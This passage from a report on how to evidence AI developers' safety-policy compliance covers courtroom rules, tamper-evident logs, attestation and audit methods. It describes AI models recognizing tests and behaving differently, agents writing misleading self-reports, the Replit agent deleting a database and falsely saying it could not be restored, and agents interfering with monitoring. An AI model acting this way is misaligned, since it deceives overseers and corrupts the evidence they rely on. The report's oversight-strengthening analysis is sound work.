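In December 2019, the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in May 2024. A public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. The presumption remained in place throughout, though in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing it. The ministry suggested that any new rule should exclude routine material such as text messages and digital photographs, and it stopped taking responses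 that April.

California has a narrower presumption. Its Evidence Code presumes that a printout accurately represents what the computer stored, but not that the stored information was right. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), the state's supreme court held that images and data from a red-light camera were not hearsay, and it declined to set a higher standard for authenticating them. A developer sued under SB 53 could therefore probably get its evaluation log admitted fairly easily, and the parties would argue about how much weight to give it.

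In that argument, an AI developer would be in the Post Office's position, because the developer has the list of known faults in its testing software and the attorney general does not. Requiring full proof that every computer works would bring back the problem that led Parliament to repeal the old rule. It would be much less work to require whoever relies on a disputed record to hand over the system's error reports for the period. In M's case, that might mean a few dozen bug reports from May and June.

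### When the test itself is recognized

Horizon recorded false figures, but a testing system can also record true figures that mislead, if the thing it tests behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that used steering, speed and other signals to detect a laboratory emissions test, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including nearly half a million in the United States.

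The laboratories' instruments measured the exhaust correctly and their staff wrote down the right numbers, so inspecting the instruments or the paperwork would not have exposed the fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One model emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. Regulators followed up, and Volkswagen admitted installing the software in September 2015.

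An AI model may learn to recognize tests during training, so it could behave differently in them without anyone installing a defeat device. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditing tool, the model had voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. A model can voice that suspicion and still behave normally, so the 13% doesn't show that the results were wrong. But when Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognizing a test, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. This suggests that its good behavior in the tests depended partly on treating them as tests.

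Whether a model recognizes a test matters more for some results than for others. If a model completes a difficult cyberattack in a test, it can carry out that attack, whether or not it recognized the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability or it may not have tried. A refusal to help an attacker in an obvious test is weaker evidence than a refusal in a conversation that looks like ordinary use. A log of failures and refusals therefore needs more supporting evidence than a log of successes.

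### Logs that an agent writes about itself

Developers increasingly have AI agents do the work that a safety policy requires, such as running tests or checking code. If the agent also writes the log of that work, the log is weak evidence. An entry reading "ran all 40 safeguard tests, all passed" is the agent's own account of its work, like a contractor's note that the job is finished, even if it looks like a machine record. The agent may have misread the results, or its training may have rewarded it for reporting success.

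In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database and wrongly told the customer that the data could not be restored. Anyone relying on the agent's report would have given up on data that was still there. OpenAI has reported that agents deployed inside the company were able to interfere with its monitoring, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

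The hearsay rule does not protect against such logs either. An independent record, like the mail gateway's in Zhao's example, gives better protection. For M's tests, the harness can record each command the agent sends and each result it receives, and the agent should not have permission to change the harness or its files. The agent's own summary is then useful as a guide to the record, and any difference between the two is a reason to investigate. If the agent reports 40 passes but the harness recorded only 37 tests, the auditor has reason to examine that record first. An agent's admission that it skipped a test deserves more weight than its assurance that it ran them all, because an agent trained to report success is less likely to invent a failure, though the admission can also be mistaken.

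### What should accompany the evaluation log

The explanatory note to the redrafted Rule 707 suggests that judges ask whether a system's inputs were adequate, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether independent people have evaluated it. For clause 4, M's evaluation log should therefore come with a short validation report written by a named person who could explain it under oath.

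The report should first show that the scoring works. A score that is too low is the most worrying error, because clause 4 applies only to models that the developer has rated High. Suppose the developer rates a model High if it solves at least 50 of 100 cyber tasks. M's successor solves 54, but the AI grader overlooks five of the successes, so its logged score is 49 and the developer can release it without following clause 4. A cyber expert can catch this by rereading a random sample of the logged failures. Five of the 51 are actually successes, and an expert who checks 30 has less than a 1% chance of missing all five.

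Even when the grader works, a task may be impossible because its target server is down or because the harness stops after two hours, a limit that made sense for older models, which stopped sooner. The evaluation team should run each task with a known solution to confirm that the harness counts it as solved, and rerun an older model whose score it knows. If that model's score has fallen from 30 to 22 since the spring, the harness has probably changed.

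Safeguard tests need to be checked for false passes. The team can run the testing software on a misuse monitor they have deliberately broken and confirm that the software reports a failure. If the broken monitor passes, a pass for the real monitor is not evidence that it works.

Validation in similar circumstances also means testing M with the tools and computing time that users will have, and making some tests hard to tell from ordinary use. The log should mark runs in which M's output included a suspicion that it was being tested, and the report should compare its behavior in those runs with the rest. After the release, the developer can compare the test results with a sample of real conversations, as the West Virginia researchers compared results from the laboratory and the road. Those comparisons come too late to prove compliance with clause 4, but they can show that the tests used to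 claim compliance were poor.

The developer should keep the full transcripts, the settings, and a dated list of known bugs, including those it decided not to fix, so that someone outside the evaluation team can rerun part of the test. A tamper-evident log makes later changes to a score detectable, but the score may already have been wrong when it was recorded.

The time zone of each record also needs checking, because the dispute over M depends on a difference of a day or two and many servers record times in UTC, which is seven hours ahead of California in June. If the misuse monitor passed at 6 p.m. on June 10 in San Francisco, the testing system would date the pass to June 11. If the release went out two hours later and someone entered its date by hand as June 10, the two records would appear to prove that the developer breached its policy by releasing before the monitor passed, when it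 had in fact released afterward.

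## Showing that a record has not been changed

An evaluation log can be accurate when the testing software writes it in May, and an employee can still edit it in August. An administrator can usually change an entry in an ordinary database without leaving a trace. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) surveyed the documentation of eleven tools for recording what AI agents do and found none that made later changes to stored records detectable. The basic remedy dates from the early 1990s, when Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records by their hashes. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommended audit trails and secure hardware so that outsiders could check AI companies' claims.

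### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry depends on every entry before it. The developer joins the previous entry's hash to the text of the new entry and hashes the two together. If E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the texts, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to," then:

h₁ = H(0 ‖ E₁)  h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ E₂)  h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ E₃)

Suppose that M's release went worse than in the earlier versions of the example. The company released M on June 10, the misuse monitor first passed on June 11, and the committee approved the release only on June 12. The log looks like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

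| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 28: M solved 61 of 100 cyber tasks; rated High | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | June 11: misuse monitor passed | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | June 12: safety committee approved release | a94b | 3fd2 |

A manager then changes "June 12" to "June 9." When an examiner recomputes the third hash, she gets e508, which doesn't match the stored 3fd2. The manager could overwrite the stored hash too, but an approval dated June 9 would still come after a test dated June 11 in the log. To hide that, the manager has to move the approval ahead of the test. This changes the hashes of both entries, and the chain now ends in 52b7. Anyone who kept a copy of 3fd2 can tell that the log has changed.

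*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves that two different sequences of records can't end in the same hash unless someone has broken the hash function. The proof works backward from the final hashes. If they match but the records differ, then at some step two different inputs must have produced the same output, and nobody has found such a pair for SHA-256. A single final hash therefore fixes the text and order of every entry before it.

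### Why an outsider has to hold the hash

None of this helps if only the developer has 3fd2. The developer can write the June 9 version from scratch, compute fresh hashes and delete the old chain, and the new chain will pass every internal check. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a prototype that sealed 100,000 records with hashes and a digital signature in 97 milliseconds on an Apple M4 Pro chip. A developer that rewrote those records and held the signing key could presumably reseal them about as fast. Beshane acknowledges that without an outside witness, an operator could also restore an older copy of the log or show different histories to different people.

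The solution is to send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. Each of these checkpoints is only 64 characters long, so an auditor can store years of them in a small file without learning what is in the log. If the developer had sent one every evening, the checkpoints for June 9 and June 10 would both be 7c1e, the hash of the evaluation alone, which would show that an approval supposedly logged on June 9 was not in the log on either evening. But changes made before the next checkpoint can't be detected, so monthly checkpoints would be nearly useless in a dispute over a day or two.

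A trusted timestamp does a similar job for a single file. The developer sends the file's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. This proves that the file existed by then, so minutes written on June 12 can't get a stamp for June 9 unless the service cheats or loses control of its key. From 1995, Surety, a company based on Haber and Stornetta's work, made cheating harder by printing a weekly hash in the *New York Times*, because changing the record afterward would have meant changing every copy of the newspaper.

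A timestamp doesn't show that the file was the only version. The developer could timestamp two sets of minutes on June 9, one approving M and one rejecting it, and later produce whichever it preferred. Checkpoints of a complete chain prevent this, because both sets would be in the chain.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili's prototype combines a signature, a timestamp and an append-only log for each run of an AI agent, and its checks rejected all three kinds of tampering tested. Beshane measured how much a system slows down when it writes each record safely to disk before issuing a receipt, which prevents a crash from erasing a record the system has already acknowledged. Throughput fell from about 27,000 requests per second to about 240. That might be too slow for a popular chatbot, but it is fast enough to record a safety committee's release approvals.

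### Merkle trees and public logs

To check one entry in a hash chain against the final hash, an auditor needs every later entry as well. The developer may not want to show them all. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs together, until a single hash called the root remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, give an example with seven entries, which looks like this with each hash labeled by the entries it covers:

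```
               root
            /        \
         1-4          5-7
        /   \        /   \
     1-2     3-4  5-6     7
     / \     / \  / \
    1   2   3   4 5  6
```

Suppose entry 4 is the committee's approval of M. To prove it is in the log, the developer gives the auditor the approval and the hashes labeled 3, 1-2 and 5-7. The auditor hashes the approval and combines the result with 3 to get 3-4, combines that with 1-2 to get 1-4, and combines that with 5-7. If the result matches the root the auditor already holds, the approval is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof, and even for a log of a million entries it takes only about 20 hashes.

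A consistency proof shows that the developer has only added to the log. When the log had four entries, its root was the hash labeled 1-4. An auditor who kept that root needs only one more hash, 5-7, to compute the new root. If anyone had altered one of the first four entries, the auditor's result would not match the log's new root.

Laurie and colleagues designed their system, Certificate Transparency, for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. If a certification authority wrongly issues a certificate to an impostor, the impostor can pose as the real site. Public logs let a site's owner notice a certificate the owner never requested, though they don't prevent the authority from issuing it. The same design works for any kind of data, so a developer could put hashes of its test reports and approvals in such a log.

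The main weakness is that a dishonest operator can keep two logs. The developer could show its auditor a log in which the committee approved M on June 12 and show California's attorney general one that dates the approval June 9. Each log would pass every inclusion and consistency check, so the deception would be discovered only if the auditor and the attorney general compared roots. Laurie and colleagues therefore conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

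A developer could show different roots to different people. One fix is to publish every root where everyone can see it. Another is to have independent witnesses sign each new root after checking that it extends the last one they signed. Private checkpoints have the same weakness, because the developer could send different hashes to different outsiders. A developer that wants to be believed should therefore publish its checkpoints.

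### Committing to a test before running it

A hash can also show that a developer did not change its plan after seeing the result. For example, the developer's threshold for a High rating is 50 solved cyber tasks out of 100. After M solves 61, someone could claim that the threshold was 65. To rule this out, the developer writes the plan on May 20, adds a long random string and publishes the hash of the two together. After the test, it releases the plan and the string, and anyone can check them against the hash. Without the random string, an outsider could learn the threshold early by hashing the same plan with every threshold from 1 to 100 and seeing which hash matched.

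Anthropic already does something similar for security flaws that its models find in open-source software. Publishing the details before anyone has fixed a flaw would help attackers, so the company lists a hash of each finding and reveals the details later. By November 2, 2026, its ledger contained 7,349 hashes. The ledger's commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records, and the company warns that they can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Readers can use the hash to check that a finding has not been changed, but only someone who saved a copy of the ledger can independently show when the hash was listed.

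A company could cheat by committing to two plans, one with a threshold of 50 and one with 65, and revealing only the one that suits it. It should therefore have to reveal every plan it commits to. Anthropic leaves withdrawn entries in its ledger and marks them as withdrawn, which makes this easier to spot. A company could also run the test in secret first and then commit to a threshold it knows the model won't reach. The hash would not reveal the secret test, though the computing cluster's job list might.

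OpenAI could commit in this way to the efficacy thresholds for its safeguards. Outsiders could later check when the thresholds were set, and attackers would not learn them in the meantime.

### Hardware attestation

A log of a test doesn't prove that the test ran on M. Hardware attestation can help with this. It relies on an enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts and shields from the machine's owner. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes the usual procedure:

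1. The chip computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software that the enclave loads.
2. The person checking sends a random number.
3. The chip signs the measurement and the number with a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
4. The checker verifies the signature, compares the measurement with that of the approved software, and confirms that the number is the one just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.

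If the measurement also covers M's weights, the misuse monitor and the test, and the enclave signs the result, an outsider can know that this test produced this result on these files. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares an ordinary agent log to a flight crew's logbook, and attestation to a sealed flight recorder. In a small experiment, Sokolov's checks detected a swapped model, a reused statement and a forged result. The experiment emulated the chip in software, so it showed that the procedure works but not that real hardware is secure.

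The costs depend heavily on the hardware. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) ran safety benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model, inside Amazon enclaves without graphics processors (GPUs). Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. Doing without GPUs raised the cost by a larger factor than using an enclave did, and the researchers expect enclaves with GPUs to be far cheaper.

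Google has since tried this with a commercial model. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside organizations had tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their questions. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and ran in an enclave with an Nvidia H100 GPU. The evaluators were AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Hiding the questions matters because a developer that has seen them can train its model to answer them. But Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models,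 and the test doesn't show that users get the same model unless the servers that run it for them also attest to it.

Attestation requires evaluators to trust the chip's maker instead of the developer. Google's pilot ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators' assurance depended on the hardware being secure against the company that operated it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 to extract attestation keys from servers with current Intel and AMD chips. Anyone with such a key can forge attestations. A developer that runs its own data centers has the access this attack requires, so an attested test is more convincing on machines that somebody else controls.

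Attestation also covers only what the chip measured. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in Meta's attested AI service for WhatsApp, eight of them severe. One was that the system loaded some configuration files after the chip took its measurement, so a malicious insider could have changed the system's behavior without changing the attestation. M's misuse monitor would have the same problem if the file that sets its blocking limit loaded after the measurement, because the developer could then loosen the limit at launch without changing the attestation.

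### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove the result of a computation without revealing private inputs, such as a model's weights, and without anyone having to trust a chip. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes such a proof for test scores. The auditor first decides how to compute the score and what range is acceptable. The developer then publishes a commitment (similar to a hash) to the model's weights, and the auditor chooses the test questions only after that. The developer runs the model and sends back the score with a proof that the committed weights produced it. Because the weights are fixed before the questions are chosen, the developer can't tune the model to the questions.

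Checking a proof takes less than half a second, but producing one is slow. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for a 512-token text takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They timed the main operations separately on artificial data and added up the times, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer. Even at the estimated rate, a million tokens would take a 13-billion-parameter model about three days. A single long cyber test can use that many tokens, and leading models are much larger. Bicakci judged in April 2026 that such proofs were still too resource-intensive to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

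A proof's usefulness also depends on what it proves. Liang and colleagues caution that their certificate covers one score on the chosen questions and is no broader guarantee of safety. It doesn't show that the company released the weights it committed to. A company that wants a low score can commit to a weaker model and truthfully prove that model's low score. An earlier version of Beshane's logging system advertised zero-knowledge proofs whose computation was unrelated to the decisions being logged, and Beshane removed them from the new version.

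### What developers use now

| Method | State in late 2026 | What a checker still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Advance commitments | Anthropic uses them for software flaws | That the company reveals every commitment, and its dates unless someone saved a copy |
| Public logs of server software | Apple uses one for its private AI cloud | That everyone sees the same log |
| Attested AI servers | Apple, Google and Meta run them to protect users' privacy | The chip maker, and that the measurement covers everything important |
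| Attested evaluations | Google's pilot and research prototypes | The same, and that users get the tested model |
| Sealed logs of AI agents' actions | Prototypes | Whoever holds the signing key |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of test scores | Research prototypes | That the company released the committed weights |

Apple's system is probably the closest to what a safety policy needs. According to Apple's announcement, quoted by Willison (2024), the company promised to list the software for every production version of its servers in a public log, and users' devices will not send data to a server that can't attest to running listed software. Researchers can check the log's consistency themselves (MacRumors, *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities*, 2024). Google also paid for a more traditional check, in which NCC Group (2025) spent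 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute service, including the attestation and the log. Both systems protect users' data, but neither shows that a model passed its safety tests.

Governments are interested in extending these methods. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* asks for ways to verify that a system runs exactly the approved weights, and lists improvements that enclaves still need before they are suitable for AI. Developers could start publishing checkpoints of their evaluation logs and release approvals now, without waiting for better chips. This would require only a hash function and a public web page, but no leading developer appears to do it.

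### A false entry stays false

All of these methods protect what someone recorded, whether or not it was true. A checkpoint published on the evening of June 9 would only have preserved the secretary's false sentence about the misuse monitor. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that someone who holds the signing key can sign a false record and no later check will detect it. The methods also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

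How much checkpoints strengthen a log as evidence therefore depends on how a dishonest developer would most likely have cheated. Suppose a developer that complied would have a clean log 90% of the time. One that didn't comply would have a clean log 40% of the time, 30% because it edited the log later and 10% because it made false entries from the start. The likelihood ratio of a clean log is then 90/40, or 2.25. Daily checkpoints rule out nearly all the later editing, which raises the ratio to about 90/10, or 9. If the 30% and 10% are swapped, so that most of the cheating happens when staff make the entries, the same checkpoints raise the ratio only to about 3.

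## Missing records and what silence shows

Suppose the developer let twenty customers try M on June 3, six days before the committee approved it, and nobody entered the preview in the log. The hash chain still verifies and the published checkpoints still match, because nobody has changed the entries in the log. The log has integrity but lacks completeness, which means holding everything that it should. Signatures and hashes can't supply the missing entry.

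Financial auditors check for invented entries by starting from the books and looking for outside proof of each sale. They check for missing entries by starting from an outside source, such as a customer's confirmation, and looking for the sale in the books. An AI agent's log often has no outside source to compare it with. Zhao cites an experiment on logs that an agent's software kept about itself, in which researchers left out some events and made up others. A hash chain over the log detected none of the 28 changes, while a log kept outside the software revealed all of them.

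### Why a developer's own log is not enough

The unlogged email showed why an auditor can't clear an agent by reading only its own log. Zhao extends this to any claim that a party always followed a policy, however well the party seals its records. Besides the assumptions that the party never invents actions and that independent writers are accurate, the proof has two premises:

- The auditor's decision rule is sound, meaning that it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.
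- The audited party could always have taken one more action that broke the policy without changing any independent record the auditor reads.

For M's developer, the extra action could be a release the committee never approved. If the developer leaves it out of the log and the independent records stay the same, the auditor can't distinguish this history from one in which the developer complied. A sound rule therefore never returns "supported" under these premises.

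A lack of evidence that M was released supports the claim that it wasn't only if any release would have changed an independent record. If outsiders can reach M only through a serving system that logs every use and that the release team doesn't control, a secret preview would appear in the log. But if a sales engineer can also give a partner a copy of M's weights, that preview wouldn't appear there, so the independent record has to cover every route to M.

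In practice, the developer might invent entries as well as omit them. That wouldn't make its log better evidence, because having more ways to deceive doesn't make the developer easier to clear of wrongdoing. It is also better for a customer or an outside cloud provider to keep the second log than another team at the company, because that team may also want M released.

Zhao's "supported" is also a stricter verdict than a civil court needs, because a sound rule can never be wrong, while the court decides only what is more likely than not. A developer's own log therefore still has some weight. Suppose a developer that complied always has a clean log, and one that released a model early omits the release from its log 30% of the time. A clean log then has a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favor of compliance. If an independent serving log would miss only 2% of early releases, finding no early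 release in that log has a ratio of 50.

### Matching releases against approvals

Reconciliation means matching two records of the same events, entry by entry. For clause 4, an auditor can compare the deployment system's list of releases with the committee's list of approvals. In this invented example, the developer had rated all four models High before releasing or approving them.

| Deployment system: first outside use | Committee: approval | What it means |
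|---|---|---|
| K, May 12 | K, May 11 | A match, if both entries have the same file hashes |
| M preview, June 3 | None | A breach if the list of approvals is complete; otherwise perhaps a lost approval |
| M public release, June 10 | M, June 9 | A match, but it does not excuse the preview |
| P, June 24 | P, June 25 | A breach, unless one of the dates is wrong |
| None | N, June 16 | The developer canceled the release, or N reached outsiders by a route the system doesn't log |

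Checking each release for a matching approval tests whether the developer followed clause 4. Checking each approval for a matching release can expose a gap in the deployment list, even though approving a model and then not releasing it breaks no rule. In the table, only N could expose such a gap. The auditor should ask for the canceled release ticket. If the developer instead has invoices for customers' use of N from June 18, the deployment list is incomplete, and the auditor can no longer rely on it for the other models either.

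Some entries will not fit clearly in either list. In Zhao's example, a mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log has only three. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account, so the verdict on that email must stay undecided until another record identifies the sender. Similarly, if the serving system shows M answering requests from a home internet address on June 1, the user could be a customer or an employee working from home.

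Comparing the two lists will not reveal a release that is missing from both, and a developer hiding a preview would want to keep it off both. Finding it takes a third record, such as invoices, contracts, a cloud provider's traffic logs or the customers' own logs. Outsiders can collect some of this evidence by asking customers when they first used the model.

### Two entries and the link between them

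Two complete lists of events may still not show how the events are related. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a record can establish a finding about how particular events relate to each other only if it captures the legal category of each event and the relation on which the finding depends.

Janssen's main example involves two AI agents at one firm. Agent A is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and agent B is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. A log shows that A read the documents and B sent a message. The firm has broken its rules only if information from the documents reached the traders. A list of separate actions cannot show whether it did, so the log would also have to record whether the content of B's message came from what A read.

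Suppose the log for M has one entry for June 9, "misuse monitor passed," and one for June 10, "M released." Clause 4 requires the test to come before the release, and the dates show that it did. The auditor still has to confirm that this monitor is one of the listed safeguards and that the developer tested the version it released.

If the developer also claims that failed tests block releases, the two entries don't show that this release waited for the test. The company may have fixed the launch for June 10 whatever the result, and the pass may have arrived in time. The release and the test would be linked if the deployment system could not launch M without a pass, as suggested earlier, and the release ticket identified the test run. An entry for June 7 reading "launch blocked: monitor test failed" would be even better evidence.

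Janssen calls the criterion necessary but not sufficient, because a record can contain all the right fields and still be false or incomplete. It also doesn't cover broad judgments such as whether a system is fair. To test the criterion, Janssen plans to give the same cases to three panels of experts. The first gets a plain action log, the second gets the log with links between events, and the third gets the links and the legal categories. If the first panel does as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion is false or trivial. The July 2026 report has no results yet. A court can get a missing link from a witness or an email, so the criterion is more useful for designing logs than for predicting what a judge will accept.

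### What courts infer from a missing entry

In U.S. federal courts, Rule 803(7) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party use the absence of an entry in a business record to show that something did not happen. The business must have regularly kept records of that kind of event, and the other side can object that the circumstances make the gap untrustworthy. In a note reprinted in the U.S. Code (2021), the drafters reason that when a record doesn't mention something it ordinarily would, that is "satisfactory evidence of its nonexistence." A treatise section, *§ 33.11 Absence Of Business Records*, gives the example of a stolen rental car, where a company's computer showing no rental at the time helps prove that no customer had rented the car.

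The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the rule to minutes in *United States v. Muñoz-Franco* (2007). Prosecutors said two executives of a bank called Caguas had kept bad news about a builder from the bank's board. The builder had finished none of the 212 homes planned for one project, and the minutes of the meeting on a later loan did not mention this. The defendants argued that the minutes were only summaries, but the court accepted the omission as evidence because the minutes described the considerations behind each loan, staff prepared them after every meeting, and the board ratified them. It noted, however, that a record's omissions can be unreliable evidence even when its contents are trustworthy. The trial judge had also limited one witness's testimony about meetings she had missed. She could say that the minutes did not mention a fact, but not that nobody had told the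 board.

How much a gap proves depends on how often people record that kind of event. Suppose the minutes of June 9 describe the results for two safeguards in detail but don't mention the misuse monitor. If the secretary normally records 95% of the results the committee sees, this omission is 20 times as likely when the committee didn't see the monitor's result as when it did. If the secretary records only half of them, the omission is twice as likely. An auditor can estimate the recording rate by comparing earlier minutes with the reports staff sent to those meetings.

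California's Evidence Code is stricter than the federal rule. A party relying on a missing record has to show that the business regularly recorded all such events and that its methods make the record's absence a trustworthy sign that the event didn't happen. This could help or hurt a developer. A developer's empty incident log is convincing evidence that there were no incidents only if staff were monitoring M closely enough to notice one and were required to record it.

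### Lost data and intent

A deleted log raises a different problem from an entry that nobody made. In federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic data. Its text, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Amendments to Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2015), sets three conditions before a court can act:

- The party should have preserved the data because a lawsuit was under way or expected.
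- It lost the data because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it.
- Nobody can restore the data or get it from another source.

If the loss harmed the other side's case, the court can then order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. It must find "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation" before it can presume that the data was unfavorable, tell the jury to do so, or decide the whole case against the party that lost the data. The presumption, called an adverse inference, makes sense when someone destroys evidence to hide it, but careless people lose helpful evidence as well as damaging evidence.

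*Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), a review of early decisions under the amended rule, reports that even gross negligence does not meet this standard. In *Barnett v. Deere & Co.*, the court found no bad faith where a company had destroyed documents under a routine retention policy. In *GN Netcom v. Plantronics*, an executive had deleted a massive amount of email in bad faith, and the court imposed a $3 million penalty. Courts can also impose milder remedies without finding intent, such as letting the jury hear about the loss or stopping a party from using related evidence.

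If M's developer carelessly wiped its test servers after a lawsuit began, a federal judge could let the jury hear about it but could not tell jurors to assume the tests had failed. A suit under SB 53 would normally be in state court, where California's Evidence Code lets the jury consider a party's willful suppression of evidence.

### Retention periods and disappearing messages

Companies can also delete evidence long before anyone thinks of suing. Rule 37(e) does not apply to information lost before the duty to preserve it arose, according to the official note quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie. If the developer deletes raw test transcripts after 60 days, those from M's tests on May 28 would be gone by July 27, and an accusation in September would come too late to save them. The deletion would not break SB 53 either, since that law doesn't require developers to keep raw test results.

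*Amended Rule 37(e)* says that a company's own retention rules can help create a duty to preserve records. If a safety policy promised to keep test logs for three years, a court would therefore have more to enforce, and auditors could check whether the developer kept the promise. Developers have good reasons to delete some transcripts, which may contain users' personal data or working instructions for an attack. They could restrict access to that material and keep the scores, settings and approvals for longer.

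Journalists and insurers can draw conclusions from a deletion without proving intent. They can ask when the company chose the retention period and whether it applies the same period to good and bad results. If the company deletes failed runs after 30 days but keeps successful ones for years, the surviving records will be misleading even if nobody meant them to be.

In February 2026, OpenAI accused xAI of "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk's xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026). xAI and its sister company X had brought an antitrust suit against OpenAI and Apple. OpenAI alleged that xAI had directed employees to use messaging tools that delete messages automatically, even while it was planning to sue. In its filing, OpenAI (2026) asked the court to treat xAI's inadequate answers about these tools as admissions.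 A party that decides to sue has to preserve relevant evidence from then on, so if OpenAI's account is right, xAI already had a duty to keep relevant messages when it told employees to use these tools. But OpenAI was xAI's opponent in the suit, and California has since accused OpenAI of withholding records of its own.

Disappearing messages can distort the record of how a developer followed its safety policy, even if no lawsuit is expected. Staff tend to raise doubts in messages and record approvals in tickets. If the messages disappear and the tickets remain, every release will look as if it had unanimous support.

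### Scoring companies on what they publish

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure compliance using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Sixteen companies had signed up to eight voluntary commitments between July 2023 and July 2024, on matters such as outside testing, protecting model weights and public reporting. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on all of them. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

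The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them scored zero and the average was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit the 17% in the abstract.)

A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to show that the company had kept the commitment, not that the company broke it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. In Zhao's terms, most of the zeros are closer to "undecidable" than to "contradicted." Public reporting is the exception because a company that promised to report its model's limitations and published nothing about them has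 broken that promise, provided the researchers didn't overlook a document.

High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks on labeling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produced either. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undercut it. They acknowledge that companies control their own scores by choosing what to publish. The study is therefore better evidence of how open companies are than of how well they keep their promises.

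### Publishing only the good tests

A developer that publishes some of its results can mislead people more than one that publishes none. Suppose a sound misuse monitor passes a certain test 95% of the time and a weak one passes 20% of the time. If the developer runs the test once and publishes the result whatever it is, a published pass is 4.75 times as likely with the sound monitor as with the weak one. If it runs the test ten times and publishes only a pass, even the weak monitor has an 89% chance of producing one. The ratio falls to about 1.1, so even a truthful report of a pass is almost worthless as evidence.

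Meta's experimental Llama 4 model scored well on the site LMArena. Researchers who studied the site found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before the release. Readers who saw only the experimental model's score had no way to account for the other versions.

The problem is easier to measure in medicine, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps its own records of drug trials. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials in the agency's files with what journals had published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

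No regulator keeps such a register of AI safety tests, but the computing cluster's job list can partly substitute for one. If a system card reports 12 runs of M's cyber tests and the job list shows 31, the developer should account for the other 19. Some may have crashed and others used an early checkpoint. The developer should record the reason for excluding each run before anyone sees its score, because a server fault is a much less convincing excuse if staff discover it only after a bad result.

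## Evidence that is cheap or costly to fake

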